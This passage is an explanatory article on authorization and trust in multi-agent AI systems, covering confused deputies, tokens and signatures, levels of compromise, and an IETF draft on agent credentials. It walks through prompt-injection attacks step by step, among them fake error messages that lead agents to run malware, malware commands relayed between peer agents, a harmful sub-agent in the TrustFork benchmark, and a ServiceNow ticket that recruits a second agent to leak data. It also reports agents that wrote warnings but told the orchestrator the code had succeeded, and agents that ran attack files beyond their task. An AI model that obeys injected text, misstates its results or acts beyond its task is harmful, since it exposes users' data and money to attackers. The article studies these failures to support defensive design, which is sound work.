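# Trust models for multi-agent AI systems: authorization, signed mandates and compromised sub-agents

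## What has to be trusted when agents delegate to agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a search function or a bank's payment interface. Companies increasingly run several agents together. An orchestrator splits a task into parts and assigns each part to a sub-agent, which may have its own tools and credentials and may assign work to other agents. Security engineers call it delegation when an agent passes on authority along with the work. The sub-agent then acts on behalf of someone who may never have dealt with it directly.

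Much of the vocabulary for delegation between programs goes back at least to 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined terms that engineers still use. Language models add a difficulty because outsiders can change what a model does by writing text that it will read. A trust model for a multi-agent system therefore has to state which components must behave correctly for the system to stay safe, and how much harm an attacker can do through the others.

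### One invoice, three questions

Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to pay a supplier's invoice for $480. The orchestrator asks one sub-agent, the reader, to find the invoice in the user's inbox. The reader returns the amount, the supplier's name and an account number. The orchestrator passes these to another sub-agent, the payer, which holds a credential for the user's bank account and calls the bank's payment interface.

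No programmer wrote that sequence in advance. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes an agent as running in a loop in which the model reads its context and proposes a tool call, other software executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the model proposes the next one. So the order of the calls depends on the text in the context, some of which strangers wrote. The reader may open forty emails before it finds the right one.

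When the payment call arrives, the bank must establish who is calling, on whose authority, and whether that authority covers the payment. Establishing who is calling is authentication. It identifies a principal, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so the unit of accountability. The user, the orchestrator and both sub-agents can each be principals. Whose authority the caller acts on depends on the chain of delegation from the user through the orchestrator to the payer. Deciding whether that authority covers the payment is authorization.

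A payment request can easily pass one of the three checks and fail another. A fraudster's program posing as the payer fails on identity. The genuine payer, working on a request from another customer's orchestrator, has the right identity but no authority over this user's account. The genuine payer working for the right user may still try to send 4,800 dollars, which the user never approved. A bank that checked only identity would stop the fraudster's program and let the other two payments through.

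### Prompt injection

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it, to change what the model does. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. In the invoice case, an attacker with the user's email address but no password could send a plausible bill containing an instruction for any AI that processes it to redirect the payment.

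In SQL injection, a similar attack, an attacker types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers fixed that with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token, or fragment of text. David C concludes that there may never be a complete fix. Developers can train models to give priority to genuine instructions, or they can label outside text as outside text. Both measures make a successful attack less likely, but they do not separate instructions from data.

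### The confused deputy

The best-known account of a program misusing its own authority is Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's operators kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. They gave it permission to write to any file there so that it could record usage statistics in one of them. Users could also choose where the compiler wrote optional debugging output. One user entered (SYSX)BILL, the name of the file that held the company's billing records. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite those records.

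The user had no right to access that file but did not break into anything. According to Hardy, the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when the operators gave the compiler its extra permission. The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who installed it, and no way to specify which authority to use for which file. This made it a confused deputy, a party tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose.

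Tymshare first patched the system with a call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown to require fourteen logical operators. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify an object and grant access to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

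The payer is in the compiler's position. Its power over the account comes from the user, but the payment details come partly from an email. With capabilities, the payer would hold no standing power, and the orchestrator would give it a ticket good for one payment of 480 dollars to one account. Nobody could then divert the money by feeding text to the payer later. But if the orchestrator copied the account number from a forged invoice, the ticket would be valid for paying the attacker. Capabilities don't establish where the details on the ticket came from, which is often the weak point with agents.

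David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers could fix Hardy's compiler because its two kinds of request were distinct in the code, but a model has no equivalent code to fix. He advises limiting what a confused model can reach, and repeats a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a party while it processes that party's text. The rule is attractive but severe, because the agent that reads a stranger's email would then have only the stranger's privileges. On a strict reading, so would the agent that pays the invoice, since the account number came from that email. An invoice assistant could hardly operate under the rule unless something other than a model confirmed the account.

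### Least privilege and checking every access

Two of the design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder collected recur throughout work on agents. Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. They justified it mainly as a way to limit damage from accidents and errors, but it also limits damage from a hijacked program. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. This requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

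Under least privilege, the reader agent could search the inbox but not send mail. Muruaga notes more generally that an agent with no channel to the outside cannot leak documents, whatever text it receives. The payer agent could make one payment of up to 480 dollars, to this supplier, within the hour. Attenuation means narrowing authority at each delegation so that it can never grow. It determines the blast radius, which is everything an attacker can reach after taking over one component. Complete mediation requires a check on every payment, rather than only once when the payer connects. If the user cancels the task at noon, a permission the bank cached at eleven should no longer work.

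Both principles are harder to apply to agents than to compilers, because they require someone to know what a job needs before it starts. This is possible when the job is to pay one invoice, but a user who asks an orchestrator to "sort out my unpaid bills" has not named the payees and may not know them. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

### What hashes, shared keys and signatures prove

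Many proposals for securing agents rely on cryptography, but it is easy to overestimate what it does. *Guideline for Using Cryptographic Standards in the Federal Government*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes three tools.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. If the amount on the invoice changes from 480 to 4,800, the hash changes too. If the reader sends the invoice with its hash, the payer can recompute the hash, and a match indicates that nothing garbled the invoice on the way. This does not protect against an attacker who can replace the invoice, because that attacker can replace the hash as well.

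An HMAC, sometimes called a shared-key signature, is a code computed by hashing a message with a secret key. Only someone with the key can compute or check the code. If only the orchestrator and the payer hold the key, the payer can tell that a message came from the orchestrator unaltered. If the reader also has the key, the payer cannot tell which of the two sent a message, and an attacker who steals the reader's copy can forge messages from the orchestrator. An HMAC is also poor evidence in a dispute with the bank, since the payer could have computed the code itself.

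A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer signs with a secret private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the recipient can use the signature as evidence to a third party that the claimed signer produced it. The *Guideline* cautions that whether signers can disown a signature is a legal question, and that the cryptography is only one piece of evidence in answering it.

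None of these tools shows that a message is true or that anyone wanted the action it requests. NIST notes that an HMAC cannot detect errors that occurred before it was computed, and the same is true of signatures. If a forged invoice leads the payer to sign an order sending $480 to the attacker's account, the signature is still valid. The same limit applies to mandates, the signed statements that some payment protocols rely on to establish what a user has authorized an agent to do.

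### Bearer tokens and sender-constrained tokens

Programs usually show their authority by presenting a token, a credential issued by a server. OAuth, the common web framework for giving a program limited access to an account, ordinarily uses bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) specifies that anyone who possesses a bearer token can use it without proving possession of a cryptographic key. If an orchestrator passes a bearer token to a payer, and the payer passes it to a tool, an attacker could steal it from any program or log file along the way.

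A sender-constrained token works only together with a key that belongs to the party it was issued to. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, published one such method in 2023. In the invoice example it would run as follows:

1. The payer generates a pair of keys and signs a short proof when it asks for a token.
2. The issuing server ties the token to the payer's public key.
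3. For each request the payer signs a fresh proof, which includes the time, a unique identifier, the web address and type of the request, and a hash of the token.
4. The bank checks that the key behind the proof matches the key tied to the token, and refuses the request if it does not.

A thief who copies only the token cannot use it. By default, though, the proof covers the address and type of the request but not its contents, so it does not fix the amount or the payee. The method also does little against an attacker who is already inside the program that holds the key. Fett and colleagues explain that a malicious script in a web page can use the page's own key to sign anything without extracting the key. They see most likely no feasible defence at that layer other than keeping the script out, and they put the problem outside the method's scope. An agent has the same weakness if the software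 around the model signs every call that the model proposes.

### Four levels of compromise

How well these defences hold depends on how much the attacker controls. A payer might hold one of two sender-constrained grants, each with terms that the bank enforces. The broad grant is a token that allows any number of payments to anyone, each up to 1,000 dollars. The narrow grant allows one payment of 480 dollars to the supplier's correct account.

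At level 1, an agent makes a mistake without any attacker involved. For example, the payer drops a decimal point and orders a payment of $48,000, or loses its connection and pays the invoice twice. Both the broad and narrow grants stop the $48,000 payment, but only the narrow grant stops the double payment.

At level 2, the agent reads hostile text, in this case an email that the attacker hopes the model will follow. Better training and filtering help at this level because they make the model less likely to follow it. But the attacker may get more than one try. Muruaga assumes an adversary who watches which actions succeed and uses that to find the limits. If the model follows the email, the broad grant can cost the user 1,000 dollars or more, while the narrow grant still allows only the correct payment.

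At level 3 the attacker controls every tool call the agent makes and every message it sends to other agents, so the model's good judgment no longer offers any protection. With the broad grant, the attacker can send 1,000 dollars at a time to their own account until the money runs out or somebody notices. Tying the token to a key does not help, because the real payer is making the calls and its proofs are valid. With the narrow grant, the attacker can only pay the supplier or refuse to. Under either grant, the attack ends when the operator shuts the payer down.

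At level 4 the attacker also holds the agent's keys. They can copy the token and private key to another machine and keep making payments after the operator has shut the payer down, until the token expires or somebody revokes it. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tested this case on their own authorization system. A stolen token worked once the attacker could also present the victim's identity credential, and Dantuluri and Sundi list the safety of that credential as an assumption of their design. The audit log would also wrongly attribute the attacker's payments to the payer. The attacker still cannot use the payer's key to widen the terms of the grant, because the issuer set them and the bank checks them.

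Each level describes a single agent, but a compromise at one agent reaches its neighbours in a weaker form. An attacker with level 3 control of the reader decides what text the orchestrator receives, which puts the orchestrator, and then the payer, at level 2. Muruaga therefore treats messages from sub-agents like retrieved documents, as data that cannot grant authority.

### Treating the model as untrusted

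The cases that follow assume that an attacker may control any agent's model completely. Dantuluri and Sundi turn this assumption into a test, which a system passes only if a fully hijacked agent still cannot exceed the authority explicitly delegated to it, cannot use a stolen credential outside the program it belongs to, and leaves a record of who did what. They write that "security that depends on the model not being hijacked is not security". Both work for VotalAI, which sells controls of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion. Muruaga, an independent researcher, reaches the same conclusion, and David C's advice to rely on safeguards outside the model is consistent with it. The assumption makes sense even if models usually resist attackers, because nobody can rule out that a model will obey the next malicious email.

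A security rule in a prompt is therefore weak. A developer might instruct the payer to ask the user before paying more than 500 dollars, but that instruction sits in the same text as the attacker's email. The model predicts a response from both, and may follow either one. The alternative is an enforcement point, which is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action. It compares the proposed payment with 500 dollars and holds anything larger until the user approves. An email can influence the amount the model proposes, but it cannot change the comparison. Muruaga insists that a rule in a prompt and a rule in code are not equivalent, even when their wording is identical. The prompt rule still prevents some mistakes at levels 1 and 2, but it does nothing at level 3.

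Enforcement outside the model still requires trust in other software. Muruaga, and Dantuluri and Sundi, assume that the identity service and the enforcement code work correctly and that no attacker has compromised them. Muruaga also lists the approval service and the audit store as trusted. These are substantial assumptions, but the components are conventional software, which people can inspect and test in ways that they cannot yet inspect a model. The enforcement code can also check only the information available to it. It can confirm that a payment of 480 is below a limit of 500 and that the payee is on an approved list, but it cannot tell from those facts whether the supplier sent the invoice.

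## Failures of systems whose agents trusted each other

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, argued that existing agent frameworks had no trust model, and they tested what an attacker could do as a result. The attacker in their experiments controls only a web page or file that an unsuspecting user asks a team of agents to look at, and cannot give any agent an order.

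### A false error message

In the simplest version of the attack, the user asks to see the contents of a file:

1. The orchestrator passes the request to a file-reading agent.
2. That agent opens the file and finds a fake permission error, according to which the file opens only if someone runs it as a program. The malicious program follows.
3. The agent returns this text to the orchestrator as the result of its work.
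4. The orchestrator takes the error for a real one and asks a code-running agent to run the file.
5. The program gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

The orchestrator trusts the error because its own sub-agent reported it. The framework doesn't record that the words came from the file rather than the operating system, and no code outside the models checks whether a request to read a file should end in running one. Triedman and colleagues distinguish the data that agents exchange, such as a file's contents, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. Orchestrators use metadata to decide which agent acts next, but they receive both as text. The sub-agents become confused deputies because the attacker's request looks like output from a trusted agent.

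The experiments covered three open-source frameworks (AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT) and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash), though only the OpenAI models worked with Crew AI. In AutoGen, the researchers tried two orchestrators that choose the next agent and one scheme in which agents take fixed turns. Their main attack used a web page that led the agents to download and run a malicious file. They wrote three versions of the fake error and two of the user's request, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 60 runs per pairing of model and orchestrator. A modified code-running agent logged each attempt to run the malicious program and then stopped.

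In the paper's summary, the web attack succeeded in 45% to 64% of runs, averaged over models. That range is probably too low, because two columns seem to be swapped. The summary lists 58%, 64% and 58% for AutoGen's three schemes, but the model-by-model results average 67%, 70% and 77%. The listed figures match the results of a different attack, which used a file already on the user's computer. Success rates varied widely across systems and models. Every run succeeded with GPT-4o-mini and fixed turns in AutoGen, while MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash ran the program only 2% of the time.

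In the most informative control, the researchers directly asked the systems to open a remote-control connection. Systems running on GPT-4o never did so, and they refused outright in 72% of runs. When the attack came through the web page, the same model ran the malicious program in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the orchestrator. The contrast is weaker for the two Gemini models, which complied with the direct request about 40% of the time. When asked to open harmless files and pages, the systems succeeded in 86% to 100% of runs.

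Another control used three prompt injections from earlier research, which succeeded in at most 1% of runs. Triedman and colleagues conclude that their attack is a new kind, but the difference in success rates may only reflect that they wrote their text for a team of agents, while the earlier injections were written for single agents. By the usual definition, their attack is still prompt injection, delivered to the orchestrator through a sub-agent.

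Some failures happened after an agent had refused or written a warning. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file-reading agent wrote some itself, with a comment warning against running it. The code-running agent then ran it. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. One agent's refusal did not stop the others because no enforcement point blocked the action after the refusal. In another run, the task was only to describe a harmless file. The agents did so, then explored its folder, found one of the researchers' attack files and ran it.

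### Requests from a peer agent

A model that refuses a stranger might still obey another agent. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to measure the difference with 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They built the agents with LangChain and LangGraph, two common toolkits, and tried to make each model install remote-control malware by three routes:

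- In the direct route, the user's own message contained the command.
- In the document route, a well-meaning user asked an ordinary question, and the agent retrieved a document in which the attacker had hidden the command as tiny white text on a white background.
- In the peer route, the agent that retrieved the document had no access to a terminal, so it passed the command to a second agent that did.

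The researchers combined three forms of the command with two persuasive messages into six prompts, and ran each prompt up to three times. They called a model vulnerable if it ran the malware even once. They also report which of the 108 combinations of prompt and model succeeded.

| Route | Models that ran the malware at least once | Combinations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 |
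| Document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 |
| Peer | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 |

The paper's figure of 100% for the peer route therefore means that every model failed at least once. Across all combinations of model and prompt, the peer route succeeded 81% of the time, against 58% for the document route. For some models the gap was much larger. Llama 4 resisted all six prompts by the direct and document routes but ran the malware for four of the six when a peer passed on the command. Claude 4 Sonnet ran it for one of the six by each of the other routes and for four by the peer route.

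Lupinacci and colleagues infer that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their design does not fully establish this, because the wording changed along with the sender. In the direct and document routes, the model read the command inside a message full of warning signs, such as odd spellings or an order to ignore everything it knew. In the peer route, the second agent received the bare command, and its system prompt told it to expect requests from other agents. The paper does not report a run in which a human user sent the same bare command, which would have separated the two explanations. The danger is the same under either explanation, because an agent that relays a request can remove the warning signs before the next model reads it.

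Another test replaced the terminal with a tool for ping, a program that checks whether another machine responds. The attacker appended a second command to the machine's address. In the direct and document routes, GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all passed the whole string to the tool, and the malware ran. In the peer route, all three passed on only the address, and the attack failed. It worked again when the researchers gave the second agent a file-search program that has an option for running other commands. A narrower tool therefore helps, but in these tests its safety still depended on what the model passed to it. A ping tool whose code accepted only a valid address would have stopped the attack by every route.

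### Newer models

The models in both studies date from 2024 and 2025. Later experiments used newer models but also changed the tasks, so they do not show how far the success rate of the same attack has fallen. They do suggest that the strongest models have become much better at refusing visibly unauthorized requests. Orchestrators still defer too readily to a bad sub-agent.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest improvement. An agent received a claim, for example that a manager had approved an expense, with an invalid proof of authorization. Over 48 tasks, GPT-5.4 requested the protected action in 0.8% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in none. The open models Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick requested it in 52.1% and 54.2%, so in about half their trials only an enforcement point in the payment tool prevented an unauthorized action. The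 tool blocked every such request because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they built it to reject every invalid proof.

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues compared unsigned claims with claims from an authenticated agent that held delegated authority. The credentials raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 chose the protected action by 33 to 42 percentage points when the claim was false, and by a similar amount when it was true. The model relied more on claims with credentials but was no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones.

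Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, came closer to testing a compromised sub-agent. Their benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator three sub-agents that serve the user and one that has a secret harmful goal. They tested eight orchestrator models in up to three software environments each, for a total of 27,826 valid runs. When another sub-agent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful answer in 72% of cases on average. In the environment where all eight models ran, the lowest rate was 48.6%, for GPT-5.6-Sol.

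Those percentages cover a small part of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues list 760 runs in which the harmful sub-agent kept its influence after a contradiction. When orchestrators could consult as few sub-agents as they liked, 73% of tasks produced no contradicting evidence. When they consulted all four, they adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of cases, down from 63.8%, but the share of cases in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points.

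TrustFork also tested whether orchestrators trust labels that mark sub-agents as inside or outside the orchestrator's own model family. When the researchers reversed these labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the harmful answer rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. In the paper's worked examples, the models behind the labels changed too, so the labels may not explain the whole rise. A sub-agent with a genuine label can still have a harmful goal, and proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine did not solve the problem. With one model, Minimax-M3, this proof raised the score for final harm in all three environments, from 17.6 to 24.1 in the worst case and by a negligible 0.2 in the mildest.

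Splitting a job among several agents can add risk, depending on how they are arranged. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) compared 13 arrangements in browser, desktop and coding tasks. Most were more vulnerable than a single agent, attack success rates varied by a factor of up to 3.8, and no arrangement was safest everywhere. In browser tests from *ORBIT* (2026), attacks on a Qwen model succeeded 17% of the time when it worked alone and 36% when it worked in a star arrangement, with one agent at the centre. The baseline rate for GPT-5.4 was about 3%, too low to tell the arrangements apart.

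### The Salesloft Drift theft

All of these experiments took place in test environments. In August 2025, however, attackers stole data from many companies through Drift, an AI chat agent that the software company Salesloft supplied for corporate websites. Drift held OAuth tokens that gave it access to its customers' other systems, including the customer and sales records they kept in Salesforce, and the attackers used these tokens without needing to deceive a model.

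Intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client alert from the law firm McDermott. Google analyst Tyler McLellan explained in Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* that one stolen token was enough to obtain the tokens of any organization linked to Drift.

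Google's report *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes what the attackers did next. From 8 August until at least 18 August, they presented the tokens to Salesforce and exported large volumes of records on accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the exports for passwords and for keys to cloud services such as Amazon's, which could give them access to other systems. On 9 August, they used Drift's email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They deleted their query jobs to hide their activity, but the logs remained intact.

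Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August. Salesloft's alert that day told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. Google disclosed the theft on 26 August. Two days later it advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in Drift as potentially compromised, whichever system they gave access to. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025), but not all of them necessarily lost data.

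Salesforce accepted any caller with a valid token and did not otherwise check that the caller was Drift. Google's list of the attackers' addresses includes rented cloud servers and exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the tokens worked from there. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, which is consistent with this, because bearer tokens are designed to work for anyone who holds them.

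Sender-constrained tokens would have stopped the attackers only if Salesloft had kept the matching private keys out of their reach. Expiry dates on access tokens offered limited protection because the attackers also had refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. The attackers gained the agent's credentials, the main advantage of a level 4 compromise, without the control over the agent's model that defines level 3.

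### ServiceNow agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find and call on each other when one of them cannot finish a task alone. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed how a user with almost no privileges could exploit this:

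1. Costello created an account that could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. From it he filed a ticket whose description instructed any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, with other agents' help if necessary.
2. An administrator asked an agent that categorizes tickets to process the new one.
3. That agent read the instruction. Software that ServiceNow calls the Orchestrator looked for a suitable helper on the same team and found an agent that can read and change records.
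4. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its text into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opened their own ticket and read the text.

By default, the agents run with the privileges of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket, but they allowed this request because it carried an administrator's authority. The second agent trusted the request because it came from another agent on its team, and nobody checked whose text had prompted it. The privilege-dropping rule that David C repeats would have blocked the copy, because the author of the ticket that prompted it had no right to read the confidential one.

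Three default settings made the recruitment possible. Both available language models supported it, the platform put agents in the same team when an administrator deployed them to the same chat channel, and it marked each published agent as available to the others. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email records out of the company.

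These are proofs of concept, and Costello reports no attack on a real customer. ServiceNow told him that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation. Costello partly agreed, and The Hacker News (2025) quoted him that November as calling the result "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". AppOmni sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but any administrator can inspect the defaults it describes.

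Costello recommends that a person approve each action by a tool that can change records or send email. This check is outside the model, but it depends on the administrator noticing that a routine categorization now involves someone else's ticket. He also advises putting agents in separate teams, each with only the agents that one task needs. An injected instruction could still mislead the categorizing agent, but that agent would have no powerful teammate to recruit.

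### Sorting the failures by cause

The Drift theft relied on stolen credentials, so its remedies concern how companies issue and store tokens. Drift's customers would have lost the same data even if it had used a better model that resisted every prompt injection.

The attacks using fake error messages, relayed malware commands and the ServiceNow ticket all exploited legitimate permissions. The code-running agents were allowed to run code, and the administrator was allowed to read the confidential ticket. Sender-constrained tokens would not have helped, since every caller was genuine. The systems could not trace a request to the text that caused it, so they acted on an outsider's text with an insider's permissions. The same thing can happen between organizations when a malicious agent joins a job through the A2A protocol.

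Authority broader than the task made these attacks more damaging, and it is the easiest of the three causes to overlook because nothing has to go visibly wrong. A user who wants to see a file doesn't need an agent that can run programs, and an agent that categorizes tickets doesn't need access to another agent that can rewrite them. Authority can also widen without an attacker. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, which it calls authorization drift, in which a limit set by the user weakens or disappears as agents divide up a task and restate it to each other. In the invoice example, a user might ask the orchestrator to prepare the payment and wait for approval. If the orchestrator then tells the payer to pay the invoice, the payer has a valid credential, a genuine request and no sign that the user wanted to approve the payment first.

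## The IETF draft on agent credentials: applying OAuth and workload identity

In that example the bank could not see who had asked for the payment or which agents had passed the request along. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing standards can supply most of what agents need to carry that information. Its six authors work for Defakto Security, AWS, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta. Some of these companies sell identity products built on those standards, so they have an interest in that conclusion.

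Kasselman and colleagues wrote the document for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper with no official standing. They published the last version under the original name in July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, then adopted the draft, and by 9 September a group document called draft-ietf-wimse-aims had replaced it.

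The July version treats an agent as a workload, the industry's word for a running program that needs its own identity. It combines standards that companies already use for other workloads and defines no new protocol.

### An identity for the payer

Under the draft, every agent has exactly one identifier, such as spiffe://assistant.example/payer. Here, assistant.example is the trust domain, the group of programs whose identities one organization manages. The format comes from SPIFFE, an established standard for giving programs identities without stored passwords. The IETF's WIMSE working group is writing a more general version of the format.

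Anyone can type an identifier, so the payer also needs a credential that ties the identifier to a key. When the payer starts, identity software checks the platform it runs on, its configuration and perhaps the integrity of its code. If the results satisfy the operator's policy, the software issues a short-lived credential, which the payer renews before it expires. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because they usually last a long time, are hard to replace and work for anyone who copies them.

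The payer can prove that it holds the key in several ways. In mutual TLS, both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates. But many companies put a proxy or load balancer in between, which ends the connection and opens a new one, so the service behind it no longer sees the payer's certificate. WIMSE therefore also specifies proofs that travel with the message, such as a signature over the web request that includes a digest of its contents. This signature would fail if a proxy changed 480 to 4,800. The DPoP proofs of Fett and colleagues would miss that change by default, because they cover only the address and type of a request.

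All of this establishes that the software calling the bank is the software the operator deployed as the payer. That would still be true if an attacker had used a forged invoice to take control of the payer's model. However, Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to the agent's credentials, so an attacker at level 3 cannot reach level 4 simply by telling the model to print the key.

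### From the user's approval to the payer's token

An identity gives the payer no authority over the user's account. For that the draft relies on OAuth, in which an authorization server issues the tokens. If the agents and the bank all use the same authorization server, the invoice payment could go as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends the user's browser to the authorization server, where the user logs in and approves access to payments.
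2. The server sends back a one-time code. The orchestrator authenticates with its own workload credential and redeems the code for an access token, without ever seeing the user's password.
3. The orchestrator obtains a token meant for the payer and presents it when it assigns the payment.
4. The payer does not forward that token to the bank. It trades the token at the authorization server for a new one that is meant for the bank, using a standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693).

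Decoded, the payer's new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "sub": "user-1842",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
  "client_id": "spiffe://assistant.example/payer",
  "scope": "payments:create",
  "exp": 1785888000,
  "act": {
    "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/payer",
    "act": {
      "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/orchestrator"
    }
  },
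  "cnf": { "jkt": "thumbprint-of-the-payer's-key" }
}
```

The authorization server (iss) signs the whole token. The subject (sub) is the user whose authority the payer is using, and the audience (aud) is the only service that should accept the token. The scope is the permission, and exp is the expiry time. The outer act, short for actor, identifies the payer as the current actor for the user, and the act nested inside it identifies the orchestrator that acted before. The last line ties the token to the payer's key, so the bank can demand a DPoP proof with each request. With mutual TLS, the line would contain a fingerprint of the payer's certificate instead.

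The bank learns from this token that the authorization server allowed the payer to act for this user, and that the authority came through the orchestrator. The proof of the key shows that the payer is presenting the token. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the standards body OpenID Foundation, contrasts this with the common practice of logging an agent's call as though the user had made it. After a fraudulent payment, an investigator with such a log could not tell whether the user or an agent had sent the money.

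Kasselman and colleagues put the user in the subject field and the agent in the client_id field, but do not work through nested actors. In the chat for a June meeting, Kasselman wrote that the act claim might help fill a gap (IETF, 2026).

### Transaction tokens inside the bank

Once the payment request reaches the bank, it may pass through several internal programs, such as a fraud check and a ledger. If they pass along the access token, a thief who finds it in a log file or crash report could try to use it for a larger payment. The draft recommends that when the request arrives, the receiving organization exchange the access token for a transaction token containing the user's identity, details such as the amount, and a unique transaction number.

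A transaction token is short-lived and cannot serve as an access token. The ledger can reject a request whose amount differs from the one in the token, so an intruder in the fraud-check program could not change the $480 payment to $4,800. But if the payer itself had requested $4,800, the token would contain that amount and the ledger would accept it.

### What a compromised payer can still do

An attacker with level 3 control of the payer could use the token shown above in the same way as the broad grant. The token's scope, payments:create, does not specify an amount or a payee, so only the bank's own limits would restrict the payments.

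The nested `act` entries do not prevent this, because they record the delegation chain without reducing the permissions passed along it. RFC 8693 lets the payer request a smaller scope than the orchestrator had, but leaves the decision to the authorization server's policy. It also requires services to base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only.

The chain omits the reader because, although it found the invoice and supplied the account number, it never had any authority over the bank account to pass on. If the attack began with a forged invoice in the inbox, the token would show nothing wrong in the chain from the user through the orchestrator to the payer. For the same reason, a chain of `act` claims would not have exposed the attacks with fake error messages or the ServiceNow ticket.

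OAuth can express finer permissions than a scope. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension from 2023, lets a program ask for one payment of a stated amount to a stated account, which the user then approves. A token on those terms would be equivalent to the narrow grant. OAuth therefore doesn't require the coarse scopes that services commonly use. But the bank has to support the extension, and somebody has to decide the terms before the user approves them.

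Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives its mission, and note that people usually express it in ordinary language. Their draft does not cover how to translate a mission into permissions, which is most of the difficulty with a request like "sort out my unpaid bills".

In the steps above, the user approved access to payments before the orchestrator had seen the invoice, so a valid token does not show that the user approved this payment. Kasselman and colleagues specify that clicking "confirm" in the agent's own window does not count as authorization. The confirmation has to lead to a grant from the authorization server, which can ask the user directly, for example with a message to their phone. The protocol they suggest, CIBA, starts with a request from the agent. They acknowledge that it fits poorly when the need for approval arises mid-task, and notes from the June meeting,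 IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), record the same problem. An attacker who controls the payer will not request an extra check, so the server or the bank has to require one.

### Proposals for the missing parts

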